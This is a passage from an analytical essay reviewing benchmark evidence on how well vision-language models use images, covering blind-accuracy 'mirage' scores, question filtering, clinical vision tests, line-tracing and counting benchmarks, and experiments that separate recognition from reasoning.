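The researchers conclude that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. That would mean every mirage score is above 0.5, but two of Gemini 3 Pro's scores are just below it. The counts may come from a separate run, so the discrepancy could be noise. Still, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest accuracy with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them, as one would hope of a model that uses the images more.

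The mirage score gives credit for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, contributed 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% on them with the images would get a mirage score of 0.71 by guessing at random without them. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) reports that random guessing scores 22.0% on its benchmark. Subtracting that from each model's accuracies with and without the images lowers GPT-5.1's mirage score from 0.71 to 0.55 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.47 to 0.22. The averages of 70% to 80% therefore overstate how much the models can work out from the text.

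### A small model that beat the radiologists

The Stanford group fine-tuned a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On test questions that had never been public, the model outscored all the frontier multimodal models and the human radiologists. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions beforehand.

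In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this result as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". The benchmark is certainly flawed, but the result is weaker evidence about the frontier models, because the small model had 100,000 examples of which answers go with which wordings in this collection, and the frontier models and radiologists did not. The small model is a modern version of the question-only network from 2016. Its score does prove that doing well on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model or a person can read an X-ray.

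General-purpose models may learn some of the same patterns from published benchmarks in their training data. The Stanford group found that Gemini 3 Pro, when given no images, did better on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM if the prompt named the benchmark.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in only 5. The researchers suggest that the model has two ways of operating. It is cautious when told to guess, but otherwise it behaves as if the image were there and draws on patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. The experiment covered only one model, and the added instruction also required a written reason for the answer, so being told the image was missing may not be the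 only cause of the drop. Either way, benchmark designers usually check for guessable questions by telling a model to guess, and that check can miss some.

### What a correct blind answer proves

A question may still need its image even if a model can guess the answer. Burgess and colleagues give the example "What colour is the grass?", where green is a good guess but the grass could be brown. They distinguish such questions from defective ones, where the wording gives the answer away ("What colour is the green grass?") or the wrong options are ones nobody would choose, such as pink.

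Burgess and colleagues' own benchmark had these defects at first. When they had a language model turn the biologists' questions into multiple choice in the usual way, GPT-4o scored 93% without the images. They then built a program that repeatedly answered each question without the image, identified the clue that had helped, and rewrote the question to remove it. Even after that, OpenAI's o1 scored 49.2% without images and 52.8% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.0% when given only the answer options, twice the score expected from random guessing. To defend the benchmark, they point to the questions that models got wrong. Three biomedical experts reviewed 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and attributed half of them to misreading the image. That is reasonable evidence that those questions need vision, but it doesn't show that models used the images when they answered correctly.

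The same gap exists for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, where it scores 47.9% without the images and 76.0% with them. These scores don't show how many questions the model used the images to answer. The images must account for at least the difference, 28.1% of all questions, but the model might have read the answer off the image in all 76.0%, including questions it could also have guessed. Blind accuracy measures how many questions a model can answer without the images, which may be more than it answers that way when it has them. Any value between 28.1% and 76.0% fits the data equally well, though altering the images can narrow that range.

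### Filtering out the guessable questions

The Stanford group proposes repairing existing benchmarks with a procedure called B-Clean. The models being compared first answer the whole benchmark without images. B-Clean then removes every question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the rest with the images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, B-Clean kept 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

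The models still did well on the reduced MMMU-Pro, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 72.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.2% and GPT-5.1 67.1%. None of them had answered any of these questions correctly without the images, so this is fairly direct evidence that they needed information from the images. On the reduced MicroVQA, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 68.8% to 23.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63.5% to 22.1%, and GPT-5.1 from 61.5% to 15.4%. Most MicroVQA questions have five options, so GPT-5.1 scored below chance even with the images.

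The way the procedure selects questions can explain this. It keeps only the questions that GPT-5.1 answered wrong without the image. If the image doesn't help and the model repeats its blind answer, it scores zero, not the 20% expected from random guessing. Random guessing is therefore the wrong baseline, for the same reason that the 2016 systems could do worse than a coin flip on Agrawal and colleagues' reshuffled questions. A score of 15.4% is consistent with a model that reads the image correctly on about one remaining question in seven and otherwise repeats its blind answer.

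The procedure also removes questions that models guess correctly. Suppose every question in a benchmark has five options and no model can do better than chance without the picture. Three models guessing independently will all miss a given question with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so B-Clean would delete 49% of a benchmark with nothing wrong with it. The Stanford researchers accept that a high deletion rate doesn't prove poor quality. Blind successes can also be unstable. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times without images on 522 tasks, and it solved 67 of them at least once but only 4 all three times. Yue and colleagues' older rule is much less likely to remove a question because of lucky guesses. A model guessing among four options gets more than five out of ten right only about 2% of the time, and three models would have to do so on the same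 question.

B-Clean understates visual ability only if it tends to delete the questions that models are better at answering from the image, and the published counts suggest that it does. With images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly. Even if those include all 456 that it had answered correctly without the image, the other 185 must come from the 586 it had missed without the image, a success rate of at least 32%. Its rate on the B-Clean questions was 15.4%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same calculation gives at least 54%, compared with 23.2% on B-Clean.

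So a model does much better on questions that it missed blind but another model guessed than on questions that all three missed. Some of that difference will be luck, since a model that misses a guessable question once may get it right on the next attempt, with or without the image. But typical cases are also easier both to guess and to recognise, so removing the guessable questions leaves the unusual slides. I expect both effects contribute, and luck alone seems unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's 54%. The B-Clean scores for MicroVQA are best read as performance on the unusually hard questions that remain.

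The researchers say that B-Clean scores are only valid for comparing the models used in the filtering. Even those comparisons are uncertain. They report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the new order depends on a gap of about five questions (1.1 percentage points) on MMMU-Pro and about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM.

### Rewording the question about the same picture

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images fixed and changed the questions rather than deleting them. They took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Three drew on the original question to different degrees. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone, to keep familiar wording out of it.

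All eleven models did worst on the version written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 64.6% to 31.6%, and the small open model Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues see this as a sign that models rely on the text of the question. When they ran six open models without images, accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%.

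The two findings fit together less neatly than the paper suggests. Models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions without the image, so text alone can account for at most nine points of the six models' scores on them. Yet those models lost 25 to 40 points when the questions changed, so the new questions must be harder in some other way. Claude rated their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, against 2.50 for the originals. Human reviewers also corrected the reference answers to 231 of the 540 questions written from the image alone, which means that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote them, had often misread the image. The experiment is better evidence that models struggle with detailed questions about images than that they were guessing on the original ones.

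Guessing gives about 25% on four-option questions, so a blind score of 1% would be out of reach there, and a benchmark's format probably decides much of its mirage score. Some of the models may also have scored low because they declined to answer, which counts as an error. In *KMMMU* (2026), a test of specialist knowledge in Korean, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without the images, and GPT-5 mini from 21.3% to 9.8%, so both have a mirage score of about 0.45. The score is lower still on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which asks for free-form answers about images and videos, for example whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the material and 6.6% without it, a mirage score of 0.12.

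GPT-6 Astra came out well after the models in the Stanford study, but the tests are too different to attribute the gap between 0.12 and 0.63 to progress. The model still invents visual details. Guo and colleagues found that its correct answers without the image were concentrated on questions with two possible answers, where it chose one and made up details to support it.

### Looking at one picture out of several

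Removing every image can't show whether a model uses all the images it receives or only some of them. Many benchmarks now present several images at once, such as two scans taken months apart, to test whether a model can combine them. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,688 such questions from 19 public benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered most of them first from the text and then with the images, and named any single image that was enough. A person settled disagreements between the two models. One image was enough for 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. In MaRVL, which asks models to check statements against pairs of photographs, questions that needed only one image or none made up 55.8%.

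Cho and colleagues then covered images with plain grey and compared three accuracies: with every image covered, with one visible, and with all visible. The recovery ratio is the part of the benefit of all the images that one image provides:

ρ = (accuracy with one − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

If a model scores 40% with no images, 60% with one and 65% with all of them, then one image recovers 20 of the 25 points, and ρ is 0.8. Across 23 open models, the median ρ was 0.78 on the questions the audit rejected and 0.18 on those it kept. This mostly confirms that the audit sorted the questions correctly, since it rejected questions that could be answered from one image or none.

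For each question that does need several images, the researchers collected the answers a model gave when it could see only one image, and checked whether its wrong answer with all the images was among them. It was for 75% to 85% of the wrong answers from three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Qwen3.5-9B, while a wrong option picked at random would have matched about half the time. The gap remained when the researchers left out answers that the models also gave with no image, so the language prior alone does not explain these errors. The models took something from one of the pictures and answered as though the others added nothing.

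The questions that passed the audit, plus some corrected and rewritten ones, make up a new benchmark of about 18,700 questions. On its 400 hardest, which the researchers checked by hand, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra 62.8%. Cho and colleagues chose those 400 because open models did badly on them, so the scores may overstate the commercial models' advantage over open ones. They ran the grey-image test only on open models, and we can't tell from scores alone whether the commercial models make their mistakes in the same way.

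## Naming objects versus judging lines, positions and counts

A model that does use the picture may still get some kinds of information from it much more reliably than others. For example, recognising a clock in a photograph is easy, but to tell the time a model also has to judge which hand is shorter and where each one points. *Technical Performance*, a survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks, GPT-5.4, was right 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Language models can explain how clock hands work, so their errors probably come from misjudging lengths and angles.

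### Vision tests for patients, given to models

In late 2024, researchers in Auckland tested three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the way a clinician tests someone whose sight may have been damaged by a brain injury. The models took 51 tests with 1,586 pictures in all. Twenty-nine of the tests came from clinical batteries, including one by Humphreys and Riddoch, the psychologists who studied H.J.A. The other 22 came from a collection based on classic vision experiments. In some tests the model had to name a drawing. In others it had to pick the shape that matched a sample, or say whether two lines were parallel. Most of the pictures cannot have been in the training data, because the researchers either generated them or scanned them from clinical material that isn't online.

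For 24 of the tests, the researchers compared the models with published scores of healthy adults. For the other 27, they tested 60 people online. They applied the rule clinicians use, which counts a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a clinically significant deficit. If healthy adults average 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points, anyone who scores below 82% has a deficit.

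GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests to which the rule could be applied, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had deficits on 16. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy adult falls below the line on about one test in 44, which is about one deficit in the whole examination.

On average, the models did slightly better than people at recognising objects, but much worse on tests of simple properties, such as comparing lengths, sizes and orientations or matching partly hidden shapes. All three scored below chance at matching a shape partly covered by another. Their patterns of scores across the 51 tests were also similar, with correlations above 0.79 between every pair of models, so the weakness is unlikely to have come from one company's design.

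The models' shortfall on the simple tests was large as well as significant. A "deficit" can be small on a test that nearly every healthy adult passes, because the standard deviation is tiny and a model that gets a few more pictures wrong than most people already counts as impaired. The researchers also relied on their own judgement, with informal advice from 11 other vision scientists, to sort the tests into levels of vision. The models' accuracy averaged 69.5% across all the tests, well above chance, so they were using the pictures.

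This is roughly the reverse of visual agnosia. The man who copied a pig accurately then took it for a dog, whereas the models often named objects correctly but misjudged lines. In people, naming an object from a drawing seems to depend on registering its shape first. The Auckland results suggest that a system can learn to name things without learning to judge shapes in general. Training on captions, which seldom mention lengths or angles, could well produce this gap. Alternatively, the language model may receive the information about shape but fail to use it.

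### Whether "blind" is the right word

The best-known test of simple visual judgements is BlindTest, also from 2024, which has seven tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross or how many squares are nested inside one another. Four leading models averaged 58.07% accuracy, and the paper that introduced the test is titled "Vision language models are blind". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the failures were interesting but the conclusion unjustified. He compared the failures to language models' trouble with counting letters, which doesn't make those models useless.

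Willison was right that "blind" is the wrong word, because a blind system could not name silhouettes as well as people do, as the Auckland models did a few months later. The mirage experiments are better evidence for something like blindness. BlindTest shows that models can take information from a picture and still miss facts about it that any sighted person would notice.

By 2025, newer models were scoring higher on tests of this kind, which Berman and Deng took as a sign of sharper vision in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025). They suspected that the models still had a different weakness, one that most such tests would miss because a model can extract a few facts from the image one at a time, put them into words and solve the rest as a language problem. Berman and Deng designed tasks for which this wouldn't work, because the viewer has to hold a shape in mind, follow a line, or decide where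 to look next from what the last look revealed.

### Comparing, searching and following a wire

In the comparison task, the model saw an object made of two to six joined shapes, then a second picture in which the whole object had been moved or turned. In half the cases, one of its parts had also shifted. The model had to say whether the object was the same. No model did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the whole object stayed in place, so that matching pictures were identical down to the pixel, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini improved by 12 to 17 points but were still more than 25 points behind the human score.

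For the search task, Berman and Deng filled a grid with coloured shapes and wrote the name of another shape on each one. The model started from a given shape, followed the labels for two, three or four steps and reported the colour of the last shape. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time. Most models scored at or near that level, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored well above it. After a wrong turn, about 30% of labels name a shape that isn't in the grid, so a person would realise they had made a mistake, but Berman and Deng saw no model go back and check. o4-mini sometimes replied that it could not read the text at all, although it correctly read all 20 randomly chosen tiles when shown them one at a time.

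The models had the most trouble tracing a wire in a circuit diagram from a port to a component. In one version every wire is the same colour, so the model has to follow the line instead of matching colours at the ends. The human scores, 100% on the first two tasks and 99.5% on the wires, come from a single evaluator on the team. Someone who had not helped design the tasks might do slightly worse, but the models were close to guessing, so the comparison would hardly change.

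Berman and Deng tested models from early 2025, and progress since then has been partial. Wizwand's *Vision Reasoning on Tunnel Vision, BabyVision, and TRACER-Bench* (2026) lists a combined score for Berman and Deng's tasks and two other tests. In May 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 61.8 and people scored 98.3.

### A test made from children's books

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 388 questions based on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. The tasks include finding the odd one out, matching an object to its shadow, following tangled lines and counting stacked blocks. Two experts had to agree on the answer before a question was included. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs, compared with 94.1% for adults. It also scored about 20 points below six-year-olds in a smaller pilot.

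The averages combine very uneven results. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported that the best model scored 20.5% on questions about counting blocks, while people scored 100%. Two other kinds of question required following lines. On one, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero. On the other, Gemini scored 13.2%, GPT-5.2 scored 31.6% and people scored 89.5%. A model's score on one kind of line puzzle is a poor guide to its score on another, so it would be misleading to say simply that a model can or cannot follow lines.

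Six months later, models scored close to adults on BabyVision, at least when they could write code. In July 2026 Kimi (2026), the Moonshot AI brand, published results for models that could run Python while they worked. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi's own K3 85.7%. Code lets a model crop and enlarge part of a picture, separate its colours or count connected patches of pixels.

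The rise from 49.7% to 90.5% reflects both better models and the use of code, and Kimi's figures don't show how much each contributed. Training on similar puzzles may also have helped, since Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 further examples to study the effect of training. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's test of single visual judgements, no model exceeded 59.7%, and the page lists no version of that test with Python.

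### Pictures that are hard to put into words

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, gave the clearest sign that solving BabyVision had not closed the gap. It introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 items in 17 kinds of task. In one item, the viewer counts the separate regions of grassland in an aerial photograph. In another, they follow a tangled rope from one end and list the labelled points along it, and in a third they count the fabric patches with the same outline as a template.

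A program first laid out each scene and calculated the answer. An image generator then turned the layout into a realistic picture, so that arrows became stones linked by footprints and loops became ropes on driftwood. Zhang and colleagues used arbitrary positions and shapes so that a short description would omit the details needed to answer the question. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 190 pairwise relations.

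Three people scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%, an average of 96.1%, and took about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort setting, solved 9 of the 85 items, or 10.6%, and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three items. With only five items per task, the individual task scores and the ranking of the models are rough, but the 85-point gap between people and GPT-5.5 is too large to be noise.

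Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort increased its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold. At the lowest setting, it solved 2 of the 85 items with the pictures and 2 without them, so on this test the pictures gave it no measurable help until it reasoned at length.

In counting tasks, the models undercounted by more as the true number grew. On the three tasks that involved listing what lies along a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and none of them completed a single path in any run. Occasional slips don't explain this, because a model that got each step right nine times in ten would finish about half of the six-step paths. On two tasks that involved listing the differences between a pair of panels, GPT-5.5 at its three highest effort settings missed every real difference and nearly always answered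 that there were none.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack active observation, which means going back to the picture to test a guess, as people do by moving their eyes. The results fit that explanation, but another possibility is that the image tokens never carried the fine detail of a crossing, in which case returning to them would not help.

The researchers also tested whether code helped by putting Claude Fable 5 into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with only the picture, the question and a place to run programs. It solved 50.6% of the items, and the equivalent agent for GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%. Each item took 12 to 15 minutes and cost about $3 to $8. Code helped most with matching and comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure it. Following paths remained hard, and none of the three agents tested counted a tangle of loops correctly.

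Writing code can replace some visual perception, but the output still has to be checked visually, and some of the remaining errors came from agents that did not check their own programs. In a maze of hedges, one agent's code misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and joined two openings that were not connected. The agent had produced an image of the supposed path, and looking at it would have shown that the path cut through a hedge.

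### GPT-6 Astra still miscounts

The newest results, from November 2026, come from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,876 short questions about pictures, most of them about text, charts and shapes. Three annotators had to answer each question correctly, working independently. The researchers removed questions that could be answered from the text alone and those that were too easy for current models.

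The scoring is generous because a model gets credit for a question if any of its three attempts is correct. GPT-6 Astra led the eight models with 65.6%. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly older OpenAI model, on some of the 21 abilities.

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reading grids | 54.3% | 92.6% |
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
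| Spotting mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Following contours | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Judging orientation from another viewpoint | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

In 2025, Berman and Deng singled out line tracing as the hardest task for models, but it was one of GPT-6 Astra's better abilities. The percentages imply that there were only 25 line-tracing questions, of which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 and GPT-6 Astra 21. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a jump that large. Grids are largely solved on this test too.

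Vision-language models do not count reliably. GPT-6 Astra's 27.5% is the best result of any model. A question was scored as correct if any of three attempts was right, so the model's accuracy on a single attempt could be as low as 9.2%. In one picture, 106 rings have the same colour as a marked one. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, then 78, then 121. The other models that Su and colleagues show for this picture gave answers between 16 and 171 and described counting region by region at coordinates.

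Other errors look like effects of the language prior. A speech bubble in one image contains the letters "cirto", and GPT-6 Astra read them three times as "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout, which one might expect in a bubble with a jagged outline. It also identified a panda hidden in zigzag stripes as a cat twice and as a tiger once. In another drawing, a little fox's head faces the viewer but its eyes are turned left, and all four models whose answers are shown said every time that it was looking at the viewer. Su and colleagues warn that such examples don't establish how common a type of error is or what causes it. They also let their annotators zoom in, so people and models did not see the pictures under the same conditions.

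### What counts as an easy picture

HumanSightBench's guideline was to design questions that are easy for people and that testing shows are hard for models. ActiveVision and BabyVision also test things that people do well. Another group of researchers asked students in an AI course for tasks that are trivial for people and hard for AI, and ended up with 235. No single model was best at all of them, and the strongest closed models beat open ones by about ten points, even where they had tied on standard benchmarks.

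A test built this way can't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. Someone could apply the same method in reverse by collecting pictures that a program measures exactly but people misjudge, such as the Müller-Lyer lines. People would score badly, but nobody would conclude that they don't understand pictures. The Auckland models already exceeded the normal human range on one or two of the tests.

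The comparison with human illusions has limits. People can measure the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler and accept that they are equal, even though the lines still look unequal. The maze agent had the equivalent of a ruler but could not tell that it had been laid in the wrong place. Human illusions are also mostly harmless outside the laboratory, whereas models make errors in counting, tracing and comparing, which are a large part of reading maps, scans and wiring diagrams.

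### Whether someone who failed could still understand a photograph

A person who has left their glasses at home would do badly on BlindTest because they could not see whether two thin lines cross, but they would understand the photograph of the garage if they could make out the people, the car and the suitcases. H.J.A. might understand a scene as soon as someone told him what the objects in it were. On this view, poor scores measure the quality of the input, and understanding is what a person does with whatever input they get. Skilled people also miss things. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that radiologists never look directly at about 30% of the nodules they miss on chest X-rays.

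But the person without glasses knows that they can't see well, and they say so, lean closer or ask. John in the tie shop learned to do this when he began to say that a tie "looks green". The models in these tests mostly gave a definite answer, sometimes the same wrong one three times in a row, and one wrote that it could not read labels that it could read. We would not give the benefit of the doubt to a person who confidently described the wires in a diagram but couldn't follow any of them.

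How much a failed test counts against understanding also depends on what the picture is about. The photograph of a man ironing on the back of a vehicle is odd because of which objects are in it, so a model that recognises them has most of what it needs. In the garage photograph, whether the luggage will fit depends on how much there is and how much room is left. A model that is bad at judging number and size can still guess the right answer, but it would probably give the same answer if the car were a removal van. If understanding requires a model's inferences to hold up when the picture changes, the weakness in counting and measuring would be a weakness in understanding this photograph.

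Understanding an everyday scene can depend on a simple visual judgement. In a photograph of three people at a table, who is looking at whom may determine whether it shows an argument, a flirtation or a person being ignored. The little fox with its eyes turned left is a cartoon version of the same problem, and four leading models got it wrong on every attempt.

People with Bálint's syndrome, which follows damage to the parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, are in something like the models' position. They can often name an object in front of them but struggle to count several, or to say which of two is on the left. Shown a picture of a family at dinner, such a patient might name a child, then a plate, then a grandmother, without knowing who is sitting next to whom. The patient seems to understand something of the picture, since they know what a family dinner is and can tell that this may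 be one, but they don't seem to understand it as the rest of us do.

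## Testing recognition and reasoning separately

A doctor could learn more about the patient with Bálint's syndrome by telling them who sits next to whom at the family dinner, then asking which relatives seem to be avoiding each other. If the patient can now answer, their reasoning is intact and the trouble lies in what they get from the picture. Researchers test vision-language models in much the same way, by giving the model what it should have seen and checking whether its answers improve. They can also keep the picture the same and change what the model has to work out from it.

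### Three versions of the same question

Suppose a test has 100 photographs of dinner tables and asks, for each one, whether three more guests could sit down. The model has to find the empty chairs, count them and compare the number with three. The researchers ask every question under three conditions. In the first, the model gets the photograph. In the second, it gets a correct description instead, such as "eight chairs, six people sitting". In the third, the self-description condition, the model describes the photograph itself and then answers from that description alone.

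Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly from the image, 90% from a correct description of it, and 75% from its own description. With the correct description, the model doesn't have to recognize anything, so the 10% it still gets wrong are failures of reasoning. For example, it might read "eight chairs, six people sitting" and conclude that three more guests could sit down. The 15-point drop from 90% to 75% comes from errors or omissions in the model's own description, perhaps because it missed a chair half hidden by a curtain. The 15-point drop from 75% to 60% comes from questions the model could answer from its own description but not from the image, where it had to recognize and reason at the same time.

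If I, S and C stand for the accuracies with the image, the self-description and the correct description, the errors divide up as

100 − I = (100 − C) + (C − S) + (S − I),

which here is 40 = 10 + 15 + 15.

These are net figures. The totals would also differ by 15 if the model had lost 20 questions by working from the photograph and gained 5 because the photograph showed something its notes left out. The self-description condition also lets the model write a paragraph before it answers, which may itself help. So "looking and reasoning at once" is an interpretation of the last 15 points, and an experimenter needs a further condition to support it.

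### A small model that did better without the pictures

*Caption This, Reason That*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports all three conditions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The pictures showed computer-generated everyday objects on plain backgrounds. Some questions were about what an object was, and others about where it was. The memory questions required comparing objects across several pictures, with irrelevant ones in between, and the combined questions required several such steps in sequence.

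| Questions | Image | Self-description | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an object is | 83.7% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Where an object is | 44.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Remembering where objects were | 42.2% | 69.1% | 89.6% |
| Attending to a location | 57.5% | 75.6% | 66.0% |
| Combined, locations, hardest level | 29.3% | 46.7% | 61.3% |

On questions about where an object is, the model lost only 0.7 points to reasoning, compared with 26.3 to errors in its written descriptions and 28.7 to looking and reasoning at once. On the hardest combined questions, reasoning caused the largest loss, 38.7 points. Using the model's own descriptions hardly changed the results for questions about what an object is. This fits the earlier finding that models name objects well but judge positions badly. It also shows that the model could often state a position correctly when it only had to describe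 the picture.

In a fourth condition, the researchers put the pictures back next to the model's own descriptions. Accuracy on the location questions fell from 73.0% to 54.5%, and accuracy on the questions about what an object is fell below the score from pictures alone, so the benefit probably did not come only from having written something first. The researchers suggest that the image tokens use up attention or interfere with the text. They conclude that the main bottleneck is integrating visual information into reasoning, and they report similar gains from self-descriptions for GPT-4o and the largest Qwen2.5-VL.

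The subtraction doesn't work for the row on attending to a location. The model did almost 10 points better with its own description than with the correct one, so the loss "in what it wrote down" is negative. A correct description can evidently be harder to use than a flawed one, perhaps because it lists things in an unhelpful order or gives equal space to everything.

Training can also raise the model above the score it got with a correct description. After the researchers trained it on 100,000 practice questions of the combined kind, it scored 73.7% on the hardest location questions directly from the pictures, compared with 61.3% for the untrained model with a correct description. The "failures of reasoning" in the table therefore describe one model before this training, which reduced them along with the other failures.

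### Letting another model do the reasoning

An earlier version of the design, *Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024), used a vision-language model to describe each image and a separate language model to answer questions from the description. Differences in accuracy reflect the quality of the descriptions when only the describer changes, and the quality of the reasoning when only the language model changes.

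Qiao and colleagues had vision-language models describe the images in MMStar, a benchmark whose questions were meant to be unanswerable without the image, and had GPT-3.5 answer from the descriptions. GPT-3.5 answered 48.4% of the questions correctly from GPT-4o's descriptions and 34.3% from those of the small model LLaVA-1.5. Most small models scored higher this way than when they answered from the image themselves, so their own reasoning was limiting their scores. GPT-4o scored lower with GPT-3.5 as the reasoner than on its own. When GPT-4o answered from its own descriptions, it scored 61.0%, compared with 61.6% directly from the image.

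In 2024, GPT-4o did no worse on MMStar when it looked and reasoned in one step, but a year later it did better on the location questions when it used its own descriptions of the images. The difference probably comes from the tasks. MMStar covers a broad range of school subjects and everyday scenes, and a paragraph of text can hold most of the information its questions require. The location questions test the kind of information that vision-language models seem to have most trouble using.

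### The same puzzle as digits and as colours

Some pictures can be converted exactly into text, so nobody has to write a description. Each puzzle in François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Researchers usually give models the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

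In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave models the same puzzles as digits and as pictures. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 relatively easy puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". At medium reasoning effort and without tools, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles from digits and 5.6% from pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.0% to 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 5.2%. People solved 73.0% from pictures.

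On these figures, o3 reasons better than the average person but recognises images very poorly. But Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words, and sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples through some other pattern, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them by size and return the second smallest. This gave the right grid, but nobody could apply it to the picture, because colours have no numerical order until someone replaces them with digits.

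When o3 was given the grids as digits and could use Python tools, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. For people, the figure was about 7%, or about 9% excluding rules the researchers couldn't classify. The people never worked from digits, and might have found the same shortcuts if they had.

With pictures, the models' scores understated how often they had the intended idea. In the runs with tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for 29.2%, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but got 5.8% right. A grid had to match in every cell to count as correct, and the models often misjudged how many rows and columns the picture had. A model could therefore grasp that the top and bottom objects should disappear and still score zero on the puzzle. Since the scores with digits overstated how often the models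 had the intended idea, the 71-point gap between o3's two scores overestimates how much worse it did at finding the intended rule from pictures.

Digits also pose a recognition problem. A hollow square is obvious on a screen, but in rows of digits it is a few 3s at the same positions in successive lines, which the model has to piece together. This may partly explain why models still struggle with the text version. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, partly because the originals have been public since 2023 and may be in the training data of recent models. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tested on digits, solved 63.5%. It scored 83.3% on puzzles about the centre of something, but 36.3% on "same and different" and 33.3% on counting. Every model got all ten test grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.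 Counting was also the weak point of vision-language models on pictures, so poor recognition may not fully explain the low counting scores.

How much text input helps a model varies greatly from one task to another. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, had models play 28 levels of a physics game made for people, who on average passed 61% of them within four attempts. The best model passed 9 levels without a text listing of the game's state, while Gemini 3 Pro passed 23 with the listing. Text made no such difference in chess. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL, without special training, chose moves worse than a random legal move whether it received a picture of the board or the standard one-line text notation. After training on a million chess puzzles, it found the best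 move in 34.1% of positions unlike those in training, compared with 32.7% for a similar text-only model trained on the same puzzles.

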